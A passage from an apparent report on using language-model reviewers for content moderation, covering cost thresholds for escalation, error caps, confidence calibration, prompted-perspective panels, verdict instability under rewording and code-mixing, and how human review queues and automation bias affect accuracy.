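The value of *t* has to include what the speaker and the audience lose when a post's reach is reduced, whether or not they find out. Because speakers may never notice the reduction, a company may be tempted to count their loss as zero. The formula would then favour limiting every post with any chance of breaking the policy, because limiting would prevent some harm with no loss counted against it.

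### Why abstaining needs a default

Chow's machine could leave a smudged character unread, but a post is always either visible or hidden. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) studies a similar problem in systems that rank things, such as shop recommendations or patients waiting for care. These systems act on a prediction when their confidence is high enough, and otherwise use a fallback chosen beforehand, such as a popularity ranking or a manual review.

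Abstaining therefore has the same expected cost as the default: *mp* if the platform publishes the post, *w*(1 − *p*) if it withholds it, and *r* if a person decides. That cost is never lower than the lowest of the three, and it can be much higher. Under safety-first costs, abstaining on the counting-centre post has an expected cost of 3 if the default is to publish and 0.4 if the default is to withhold, a difference that is lost if the log records "no verdict" in both cases.

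Abstention still makes sense when the reviewer has no usable estimate of *p*, perhaps because it can't read the language. The platform then has to set the default from what it knows about such posts. If 1% of them break the policy, the expected loss per post under the safety-first costs is 0.05 for publishing and 0.99 for withholding. If 40% do, it is 2 for publishing and 0.6 for withholding. The platform shouldn't use its overall violation rate, because the posts a reviewer can't assess aren't a random sample. People would have to check some of those posts to estimate how many are violations. The default can also differ between rules, so a platform might publish a suspected insult but withhold a suspected home address.

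### Who sets the costs

Choosing *m*, *w* and *r* is harder than the arithmetic. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by staff of the company Zefr, shows how a business might choose these values. It prices human review at the reviewer's hourly rate multiplied by the time taken, and a mistake at the lost customer lifetime value, meaning the future income the company loses when undetected errors drive customers away. Review then costs about 0.64 times as much as a mistake.

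This sum leaves out the speaker's loss. It counts a wrongful hold only if a customer leaves because of it, so it omits the harm to a speaker who stays but posts less, and to readers who never saw the post. The method also undercounts missed violations, because the target of a threat may not be a customer, and it assigns the same cost to both kinds of error.

The ratio also implies, strangely, that a platform would save money by never consulting a person and always going with the likelier verdict. If either mistake costs 1, escalation is worthwhile only when review costs less than 0.5, and here it costs 0.64. Bachar and colleagues nevertheless find that escalation is worthwhile, partly because their formula counts the same harm twice. It charges the full cost of a mistake when the model's error gets through, and also subtracts that cost when a person catches the error. With their ratio, escalating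 a verdict therefore becomes cheaper than trusting it once the verdict has a 32% chance of being wrong. Counting the harm once would raise that threshold to 64%.

Elkan warned about this kind of mistake in 2001. A widely used set of German credit data came with a cost table in which refusing a loan to a bad customer cost 0 and refusing one to a good customer cost 1. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged either way, so the two entries should be equal. The table listed a missed profit as a loss but didn't list an earned profit as a gain. Elkan recommends measuring every cost and benefit from the same baseline, such as the situation before the decision.

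Bachar and colleagues wanted to compare ways of predicting a model's mistakes, and they report that other ratios didn't change which methods did best. They also accept that real costs vary with severity and with how much risk a platform will tolerate. But a company that copied the ratio into a live system would be using it to decide what people may say.

Even well-meaning companies have a reason to get these figures wrong. The cost of review appears in their own budget every month, while most of the harm from both kinds of error falls on other people. Yadav says that the costs "encode a contested value choice", and tests 15 combinations of them instead of defending one. A platform could do something similar before arguing about exact numbers. The safety-first and speech-first costs are far apart, yet under both of them the reviewer passes everything below 0.1 and holds everything above 0.9,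 so the two sides only need to settle what happens to the posts in between.

Any threshold for holding posts implies how bad each mistake is relative to the other, even if nobody chose the costs. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so act as if the threshold were 0.5, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If a reviewer with no human help holds posts only above a threshold *T*, it treats a false hold as *T*/(1 − *T*) times as bad as a false pass, or nine times as bad when *T* is 0.9. A platform could publish this ratio for each rule so that outsiders could dispute it. A language model that simply answers "remove" or "keep" also has a threshold, but nobody chose that threshold, and it can't be read directly from the model's answers.

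### Capping errors instead of pricing them

Some losses may not be measurable on the same scale. A moderator's time can be valued by the hourly wage, but a week of fear or a protest that nobody heard about has no such price. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, mention the difficulty of setting a cost for refusing to decide when refusals and errors are measured in different units. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) raises the deeper problems that people may not agree on the costs and that assigning them at all may be morally unacceptable.

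The alternative is to cap an error rate. A platform could promise to hold no more than one innocent post in 1,000, and then catch as many violations as it can within that limit. Statisticians call this approach Neyman–Pearson classification. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) defines it as minimising one error rate while keeping the other below a chosen level, such as 5%. Outsiders can check such a promise more easily than a ratio between two harms. The approach also suits people who think wrongful censorship should be limited whatever the benefits of catching more violations.

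A cap on false holds still implies a trade-off between false holds and false passes. Franc and colleagues prove that assigning a loss to each refusal, capping the expected loss among the cases a system decides, and requiring it to decide a minimum share of cases all lead to the same form of rule. The system decides a case when the expected loss from its best answer is low enough, and otherwise declines. If staying within the cap means holding only posts with more than a 0.9 probability of breaking the rules, the platform is again acting as if a false hold were nine times as bad as a false pass.

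Platforms can also cap escalation. This approach applies when nobody can say what a review costs but there is a limit to how many posts staff can read. Under the three-way rule, the platform raises *r* until the escalated posts fit that limit. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow solved this version of the problem in 1957.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that a threshold that keeps within the cap on a sample can still exceed it on the whole population. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *ConformalGuard*, which studied phishing and spam filters for email rather than moderation of posts. They tuned a filter based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails, but it flagged 4% of new legitimate emails.

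They then set the threshold another way, by running the filter on 2,000 emails already known to be legitimate and ranking the scores. The filter could flag a new email only if its score was so high that at most 1% of legitimate emails would reach it. The 1% limit holds on average, as long as new legitimate emails resemble the old ones. The filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of legitimate emails, but the share of bad emails it caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, that share fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so they couldn't set the threshold just under the limit and had to use one that flagged only 0.1% of legitimate emails.

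Bista and colleagues also set lower caps for harsher actions. At most 10% of legitimate emails may receive anything other than automatic clearance, at most 1% may go to a specialist or be blocked, and at most 0.5% may be blocked automatically. A platform could similarly allow more mistaken labels than mistaken removals. But the caps apply to legitimate emails as a whole, and Bista and colleagues say they don't guarantee equal treatment of different groups.

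A platform that wants to protect speakers should also cap the share of innocent posts it holds, rather than the share of its holds that are wrong. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 posts on a forum are spam, and a reviewer holds all 900 along with 90 of the 100 innocent posts. Only about 9% of its holds are wrong, roughly the figure Meta reports for its own removals, but it has held 90% of the innocent posts. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, draw the same distinction with medical tests, where few of the people labelled ill may be healthy even though the test mislabels a large share of the healthy.

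Capping false holds alone puts no limit on false passes. Rava and Gang tested this kind of one-sided cap on data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. When they capped one error rate at 25%, the other was well above 25%. They therefore cap both and let the system leave uncertain cases undecided. The rule that leaves the fewest undecided again has two thresholds, and it gives a verdict only on cases that fall outside them. Both error rates were then typically below 25%, but they cover only the people who received a verdict. A reviewer could meet almost any pair of caps by deciding very few cases, so a platform that adopts them also has to report how many posts the reviewer left undecided and what happened to them.

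## How a reviewer can tell that it is unsure

The rules for passing, holding and escalating a post all start from the probability that it breaks the policy. The platform has to derive this probability from the language model's output, since the model gives no direct measure of it. Different methods can give quite different probabilities for the same post.

### Calibration and ranking

A reviewer is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures how far a reviewer falls short of this. Testers sort its verdicts by confidence into groups, often ten, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its group. A reviewer that reports 95% confidence in every verdict and gets 75% of them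 right has an expected calibration error of 0.20.

A platform also wants to know which verdicts to double-check, so it needs a confidence signal that ranks wrong verdicts below right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the reviewer was less confident about a randomly chosen wrong verdict than about a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a signal separates other groups, such as violations from innocent posts, or comments that divide human raters from comments that don't.

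A reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it reports 90% confidence in every judgment and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which judgments are wrong. A reviewer that reports 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong separates the two perfectly, but it is far too confident in its wrong judgments.

Calibration also depends on what share of posts break the policy. Suppose a reviewer is well calibrated on a test set in which half the posts break the policy, and it gives one post an 80% chance of being a violation, or odds of 4 to 1. On a platform where only 1% of posts break the policy, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or about 4%. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the model Llama 4 applied the policy of the social network Bluesky, and only 30% of its flags were correct on random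 posts, compared with 87% on a set of moderated posts. A platform therefore has to check calibration on the mix of posts its reviewer will see.

### Confidence from a single model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. A platform can ask for a one-token verdict, such as 1 for a violation and 0 for none, and read the probability of each. If the counting-centre post gets 0.57 for "1" and 0.38 for "0", with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.57/0.95, or 60%. This needs no extra calls to the model, but some companies don't reveal token probabilities.

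The platform can instead ask the model to state its confidence, which works with any model. But the answer is also generated text, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that it may reflect the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the reasoning before it. Stated confidence also tends to come in round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91% of the figures from models without built-in reasoning were multiples of five. This makes it hard for a platform to set a fine threshold, as with the email filter whose ten possible scores left nothing close to the intended limit.

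A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and count how often the verdicts agree. If seven of ten runs return "hold", the estimated confidence in holding is 70%. This multiplies the computation each review needs, and it misses errors that the model makes every time.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared all three methods on about 1,400 items from seven existing collections, half harmful and half benign. Four of the collections consist of prompts to chatbots or exchanges with them, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often a reviewer would misjudge human posts. The test does show how a model's confidence relates to its errors when it judges text. The six general-purpose models were overconfident. Their confidence, measured by token probabilities, averaged 94%, but they were right 74% of the time.

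The last two columns of the table show each model's error rate on all items and on the half it was most confident about.

| Model | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
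| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but worse at ranking errors. Agreement over five repeated runs was the weakest guide to errors for five of the six. OLMo had the best-calibrated stated confidence, yet handing half its items to a person would still leave it wrong on a quarter of the rest. A platform might reasonably use stated confidence to set its thresholds and token probability to choose which posts people should check.

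An average calibration error can also hide poor calibration on one type of item. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items. Its calibration error was only 0.03 on harmful items, because it correctly flagged nearly all of them with high confidence, but 0.73 on benign items. Anyone worried about false holds should check the calibration error on benign items separately.

These models are small, and most are now old. Yadav tested 14 frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and found that their stated probabilities had calibration errors between 0.05 and 0.19. The test used only 56 comments, so the ranking of the models means little, but the best of them seem much less overconfident than Hu's six.

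Overconfidence is fairly easy to reduce. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a fixed number, which moves every probability towards 50%. With a divisor of 5, an estimate of 99% becomes 71%. Hu fitted one divisor per model, from 2.7 to 9.0, and cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the estimates, so it doesn't help the platform find errors.

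Hu notes that no verdict changes either, but that is true only when the reviewer picks the likelier answer. Under the safety-first costs described earlier, a reviewer passes posts below 10% and escalates those from 10% to 50%. A divisor of 5 turns an estimate of 1% into 29%, so a post the reviewer would have passed now goes to a person. A platform that recalibrates its reviewer should expect its workload to change, perhaps by a lot.

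### How written reasoning affects confidence

Writing out reasons before a verdict can make a reviewer worse at judging its own doubts. Bachar and colleagues had models write exactly three reasoning steps before each moderation verdict. This inflated the models' confidence and made their calibration worse, so the researchers left the written-reasoning versions out of their main results.

One likely cause is that a model conditions its verdict on the text it has just written. After three sentences in favour of removal, "remove" is the natural next word, even if the model could as easily have argued for keeping the post. The token probability then shows how well the verdict fits the argument and no longer reflects the doubt about which argument to make.

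Repeated runs can recover some of that doubt, because each run may produce a different argument. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Token probability was the best-calibrated signal in 13 of 16 comparisons when the models answered without written reasoning, but agreement across repeated runs was best in 13 of 16 when they wrote out their reasoning. The tasks included naming pet breeds and solving math problems, so the result may not carry over to moderation. Still, a platform that switches to a reasoning model has good reason to reconsider which signal it uses.

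The evidence is more favourable for models trained to reason than for ordinary models told to show their work. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy in five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 in the others. In Hu's test, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a reasoning model's output had a calibration error of 0.109, down from 0.368, and flagged far fewer benign items. Both comparisons are between different models, so the training may have improved much else besides calibration.

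*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested models that answered a question and then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their reported confidence followed that decision more closely than whether the answer was right, and this was also true of reasoning models. A reviewer like that reports high confidence when it is ready to act, which is when a platform most needs an independent check.

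### A second model that predicts errors

Since each signal catches something the others miss, a platform can combine them. Bachar and colleagues asked the reviewing model for one of four codes:

- 0 means the content doesn't fall under the rule.
- 1 means it does.
- 2 means "inconclusive evidence", for example because a transcript is missing or an image is unclear.
- 3 means "inconclusive definition", because the policy doesn't settle the case.

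Each code is a single digit, so the token probabilities are easy to read. The last two codes separate doubts about the content from doubts about the policy. The researchers propose sending posts with code 2 to senior reviewers and using those with code 3 to revise the policy. The codes don't cover a conflict of values, and models used them in fewer than 5% of cases.

Next, the researchers trained a second, much simpler model to estimate the probability that the first model's verdict was correct. Its inputs were the token probabilities, the stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" codes, and it learned how much weight to give each from examples with known labels. The platform trusts the verdict if the estimated probability is high enough and escalates it otherwise.

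They tested the method on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The gains on text varied widely between models. For GPT-4o-mini, the AUROC for spotting errors rose from 0.84 with the best single signal to 0.93 with the combined predictor, while for GPT-4o it stayed at about 0.91. On the videos, it rose for three models and fell for six, though only slightly for some of them.

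The reduction in human work was clearer. With GPT-4o-mini on text, the cheapest single-signal rule escalated 331 cases, while the combined predictor escalated 148. The published scores imply that the single-signal rule caught roughly 115 of the 150 errors and the predictor roughly 105. Most of the reduction therefore came from sending fewer correct verdicts to people, though a few more errors got through. The cost savings that Bachar and colleagues report are less reliable because of the double counting in their formula.

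Token probabilities contributed most to the predictor for most models, but removing stated confidence from it still raised costs by roughly 5–15%. This suggests a platform should collect both where it can.

The method needs hundreds or thousands of posts with trusted labels, but on a contested post the "correct" label may be just one person's opinion. In that case, the predictor learns to forecast disagreement with that person. The prompt also told the model to act as a company's chief marketing officer. That suits Zefr, which helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content, but deciding where an advert may appear is different from deciding what a person may say.

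### Contested posts and costly mistakes

A reviewer can be almost certain of a verdict that nearly half of all people would reject. If 55% of raters would call a comment toxic, the majority verdict is "toxic", and a model that predicts majority verdicts well should be confident about it.

Yadav measured the difference on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection that records the share of human raters who found each comment toxic. The reviewer was a commercial model, which Yadav calls "System One", that returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. It answered ten yes/no questions about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic, six were about particular kinds of toxicity (severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content), and three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted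 a person.

Yadav tested how well two signals could pick out the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. Native confidence is how far the answer to the main question lies from 50%. Spread across sub-questions is the average uncertainty of the answers about the six kinds of toxicity, so it is high when several of them are close to 50%. Native confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, while spread across sub-questions had an AUROC of 0.75.

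A model's native confidence can miss disagreement among human raters. In one case, the model gave a 96% probability of toxicity to a sarcastic comment thanking someone for "demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", but only 59% of raters considered the comment toxic. Repeated sampling would have done little to reveal this disagreement, because the model's answers barely changed from one run to the next.

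The order reversed when Yadav compared how well the signals reduced costs. This comparison used the safety-first costs and scored each signal by its average cost across different levels of escalation, so lower scores are better. Native confidence scored 0.504, spread across sub-questions scored 0.542, and escalating comments at random scored 0.546. A perfect signal would have scored 0.417.

Yadav treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability of a violation. When raters split evenly, holding the comment and sending it to human review both have an expected loss of 0.5, so escalating it gains nothing. The expected loss from acting automatically is highest at a probability of one in six, where most raters would pass the comment but a mistake would be serious.

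Native confidence did well here partly by luck. System One greatly overstated toxicity, so a raw score of 50% corresponded to a true share of only 24%. Comments escalated for having raw scores near 50% were therefore fairly close to the one-in-six threshold. After recalibration, escalating the comments nearest a true 50% was worse than choosing at random. Ranking comments by decision risk, using recalibrated probabilities, did as well as native confidence and doesn't depend on a lucky error. A platform with calibrated probabilities should rank comments by decision risk.

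Contested posts therefore need their own route. A system that escalates only to reduce the expected harm from its mistakes has no reason to send a person a post that splits opinion evenly. It may hold the post if it is set to put safety first, or pass it if it is set to put speech first. Either way, the platform takes a side in a dispute between its users without anyone noticing the dispute. A contested joke needs a value judgement, probably from more than one person, while a post that may contain somebody's home address needs one person who can quickly check whether the address is real. If both wait in one queue sorted by a single score, at least one of them will be in the wrong place.

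The 0.75 result for sub-questions does not hold everywhere. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the AUROC was 0.61 for spread and 0.56 for native confidence. Spread also did better than native confidence for a general-purpose language model, but worse for Perspective, Google's specialist toxicity detector, whose native confidence already followed human disagreement quite well.

The advantage disappeared on a second collection of 7,599 comments from another platform, which raters had judged for hate speech rather than toxicity. Spread had an AUROC of 0.52 there, although the model could still identify hateful comments (0.81). Yadav's explanation is that sub-questions reveal disagreement only when they cover what people disagree over. Whether a comment is obscene or sexual may help explain a split over toxicity but not a split over hate speech.

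A further test on the first collection supports this. The three questions about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets had an AUROC of 0.52, and every set of three questions about kinds of toxicity did better, so the number of questions doesn't explain the difference. But the six successful questions came from Civil Comments' own categories, which favored them. Nobody has yet shown that questions written specially for hate speech would restore the advantage. A platform using this method would have to find out what its own users disagree about under each rule and write questions about those disagreements.

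### Panels of prompted perspectives

Wawer and Chudziak looked for disagreement on the same hate-speech collection where Yadav's sub-questions had failed. Each of the five differently prompted copies of one model in their panel, described earlier, gave a verdict and written reasons. They turned each set of reasons into a list of numbers representing its meaning to calculate how similar the reasons were. They counted the copies as agreeing if at least four of the five reached the same verdict. Whether the verdicts agreed and whether the reasons were similar together give four patterns, which they compared with the spread of human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

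| Reasons | Verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak had identified similar reasons with split verdicts as a likely sign of a conflict of values, since the copies cite the same considerations but weigh them differently. Comments with this pattern did divide people most. One complained that unnamed people had "lost touch with reality" and were destroying what "we" had built. The copies told to prevent harm and to apply community norms chose to remove it, while those told to protect free expression and to follow the law chose to keep it. But Wawer and Chudziak admit that missing context could also explain the split, because nobody could tell who the comment was about.

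The table gives less support to another part of their theory, where they suggest that a platform can safely automate cases in which both reasons and verdicts agree. People disagreed more about those comments than about comments where the copies reached the same verdict for different reasons. With only 41 comments, the difference may be due to chance, but the result isn't a good basis for automation. The panel also split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, which is too many for a platform to escalate them all. Splits are probably rarer in ordinary traffic, which this sample didn't represent.

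The combined signal had an AUROC of 0.72 for identifying the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement. The AUROC was 0.61 for a single copy's stated confidence, 0.64 for ten repeated runs, and 0.66 for the split in the panel's votes. A small model trained on 200 comments with known human ratings did slightly better than the combined signal, at 0.73. The panel's advantage disappeared when all five copies received the same prompt, so it came from their different instructions.

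The five perspectives may not stand for five kinds of people. The panel's signal has a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement, so it accounts for only about 17% of the variation. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) combined several models with several expert personas, and its results suggest that the choice of model affects judgements more than the persona does. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.68 to 0.90 when one model played different experts, but only 0.48 to 0.64 when different models played the same expert.

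Human opinions don't follow simple personas closely either. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, reports that persona variables explain only a small fraction of the variance. In *Bridging the Gap* (2025), prompting a model to consider several perspectives on offensive language changed its prediction on 973 of 3,057 texts. Most of the changes that made it disagree with the majority of raters were from "acceptable" to "offensive", often on ironic texts. A platform that used a panel of simulated perspectives to decide cases, and not just to find uncertain ones, could hold back more innocent speech.

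A prompted panel is therefore useful for flagging disputed posts, which it finds better than a single model's confidence does. But its votes don't measure what users think. If three copies of a model vote to remove a post and two vote to keep it, the platform can't infer that 60% of its users want the post removed.

Mixing models from different companies on one panel would produce more disagreement, but that isn't obviously better, because the models may differ only in their training data and not represent views that anybody holds. Wawer and Chudziak repeated their test with models from three companies and got similar results each time, but they never mixed companies on the same panel.

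### Verdicts that change when the meaning stays the same

A reviewer can report high confidence and still change its verdict when the wording changes trivially. No signal from a single answer will reveal this, so the platform has to change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the verdict stays the same.

The order of the possible answers shouldn't affect a reviewer's decision. Hu asked models to choose (A) to flag a text or (B) to leave it, then swapped the letters. Before the swap, OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the harmful items in a set of moral judgements and wrongly flagged 3% of the benign ones. After it, the model missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. Two of the four models tested switched between flagging too little and flagging too much on some of the collections, while the other two kept the same tendency throughout.

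The language of a post can also affect the reviewer's decision. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) studied code-mixing, the common online practice of combining languages in one message. They used software to rewrite 3,017 English texts, some hateful and some not, in a mixture of Tamil and English. The reviewer sorted each version into "allow", "flag" or "review" using thresholds chosen on English texts. It put the two versions in different categories for about 27% of the texts.

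| | English | Tamil–English mix |
|---|---|---|
| Non-hateful texts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful texts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Texts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% |

Mixing languages made the reviewer stricter. It allowed the statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group, but flagged it when it was written in a mix of languages. The reviewer also missed fewer hateful texts, so a platform that counted only missed violations would have recorded an improvement. But people who mix languages would have waited for human review about twice as often.

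The reviewer in this study was a version of BERT, a much smaller and older kind of language model, trained for the task on English examples. Software wrote the mixed versions, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of the first batch for poor quality. The 27% therefore isn't an estimate for today's large models or for real Tamil speakers' posts. The test is easy to repeat with any reviewer and any pair of languages.

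A reviewer can also treat different results on two versions of the same text as a sign of doubt. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues sent a text to human review whenever this happened. This cut the share of non-hateful mixed texts that the reviewer flagged from 10.4% to 4.6%, and the share of hateful ones it allowed from 1.1% to 0.3%, while the share of texts sent to people rose from 29.7% to 35.5%. Escalating on low confidence instead produced fewer false flags (3.2%) but sent 41.7% of texts to people. The method assumes that the platform has both versions, but in practice the platform would have to translate the post and risk a mistranslation like Meta's "future president".

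Changing the model can also change the verdict. Equally accurate models can give different answers on individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Gomez and colleagues raised this concern about moderation in 2024 and tested models that differed only in the random seed used in training. They kept 35 versions of one model that performed about as well as the published original. On 34% of texts, at least two of the 35 disagreed, but that figure rises with the number of models compared. On average, two of the models disagreed with each other on 8.3% of texts.

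Even 8.3% is a lot when the models differ only by chance. In a second family of models, these conflicts were more than twice as common on racist texts as on misogynist or misandrist ones. Gomez and colleagues point out that detecting the problem requires comparing several models. A speaker whose post a reviewer holds cannot know that an equally good model would have passed it.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. *xList-Hate* (2026), which breaks hate-speech detection into a checklist of questions, cites earlier research in which language models often disagreed markedly about the same content. But in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, recent models including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 made largely consistent decisions. Better instructions may explain some of the difference, because those models were given typical examples, and "hate speech" without a detailed definition leaves much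 more room for interpretation.

A platform could run a second model and send a text to a person whenever the two disagree. At the rate Gomez and colleagues found, that would be about one text in twelve. As models become more alike, fewer texts will be escalated, but the check will also become less useful, because two models that share a mistake will agree on it.

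## Sending posts to human reviewers, and what happens while they wait

A platform that escalates one text in twelve needs people to read those texts, and large platforms have very few reviewers for the amount that users post. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 human reviewers in spring 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Escalated posts therefore wait in a queue. The platform has to decide which posts enter the queue, who reviews them, what the reviewer sees, whether a post stays visible while it waits, and what to do when posts arrive faster than reviewers can judge them.

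### Which posts join the queue

Suppose an AI reviewer judges 10,000 cases a day and would get 1,000 wrong on its own. People can decide 2,000 of the cases. If staff pick those at random, they will see about 200 of the mistakes. Using a good signal of doubt to pick the cases might raise that to 700.

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed scoring the model and the moderators as one system. Their "review efficiency" is the share of escalated cases that the model would have got wrong. If people can read a share α of all cases, then

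system accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency.

In the example, selecting posts at random gives 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 92%. With the same model, selecting them using the good signal gives 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 97%.

Kivlichan and colleagues tested two ways of choosing comments for human review, using versions of BERT on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. One sent reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores, and the other sent those with scores nearest 50%, which the model was least sure about. The second method raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, it also improved the whole system more than any change of model did. The moderators in these tests were simulated and never made a mistake.

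In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. They then simulated moderators who started with the tweets that scored highest on predicted hatefulness and early engagement combined. No automated tool they tried, including GPT-5.1, could reliably separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones. But the best specialised models ranked about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2%, which is good enough to order a review queue. GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers in this test, so it couldn't be used to rank tweets.

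These two approaches suit different systems. Kivlichan and colleagues let the model decide every case that people don't read, so reviewers help most by reading the cases the model may get wrong. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, unread tweets stay up, so reviewers help most by reading tweets that are probably hateful and widely seen. Ranking cases by the expected loss if nobody reads them works for both systems.

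Escalating only doubtful posts also misses the AI reviewer's confident mistakes. If it misreads a new slogan with full confidence, it doesn't escalate the post and gets no human label to learn from. Lykouris and Weng reserve a small priority queue for posts whose labels would most improve later decisions. Having humans check a random sample, say 100 of the 2,000 daily decisions, would also catch some of these mistakes.

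### Who takes the case and what they see

Contested posts need more than one reviewer. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on moderation logs to predict which cases would divide a community's moderators, and sent those cases to a panel. Moderators who tried it on real cases resolved the difficult ones more confidently. But if 200 contested posts a day each go to three people, they take up 600 of the queue's 2,000 daily decisions, and 400 other posts go unreviewed.

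Reviewers also go off shift, and they make more mistakes when tired. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns which of the currently available experts to consult, even as their reliability changes. The method requires feedback on whether the chosen expert was right, which is impossible to get for a contested post.

The 97% in the example assumed that the human reviewers make no mistakes. If they instead correct 60% of the 700 wrong verdicts in the queue (420) and wrongly overturn 5% of the 1,300 right ones (65), the net gain is 355 cases rather than 700. The system's accuracy is then 93.6%, and about half the benefit of human review is lost.

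Human reviewers may leave an AI's wrong verdicts alone because they trust it, a tendency known as automation bias. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a model's suggestions on questions where it had little confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The suggestions didn't clearly do harm, since people who saw them were no less accurate on the questions the model got wrong than people who didn't. But reviewers who accepted wrong verdicts at that rate would leave most of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

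The effort of disagreeing also affects whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure after flagging an error. Bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Checking emissions figures is very different from judging speech, but moderation software can easily create the same problem. Tired moderators will tend to agree with the model if agreeing takes one click and overturning it requires a written justification.

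Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than other people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. Trained moderators are experts, but those who have to clear hundreds of posts in a shift may behave more like crowd workers paid by the task.

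Deferring to a suggestion can also help if the suggestion is good. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. In half of the design, participants saw suggestions that were labelled as AI output but that the researchers had prepared from real moderators' judgements. The suggestions reduced most of the participants' biases towards the merchant, the stronger party, but amplified a few.

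The best evidence on whether to hide the model's verdict from moderators comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking claims, but that showing its label, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and evidence led people to trust it more appropriately. For the counting-centre post, that would mean showing the moderator the surrounding conversation and the rule on intimidation, and revealing the model's verdict only after the moderator has recorded their own.

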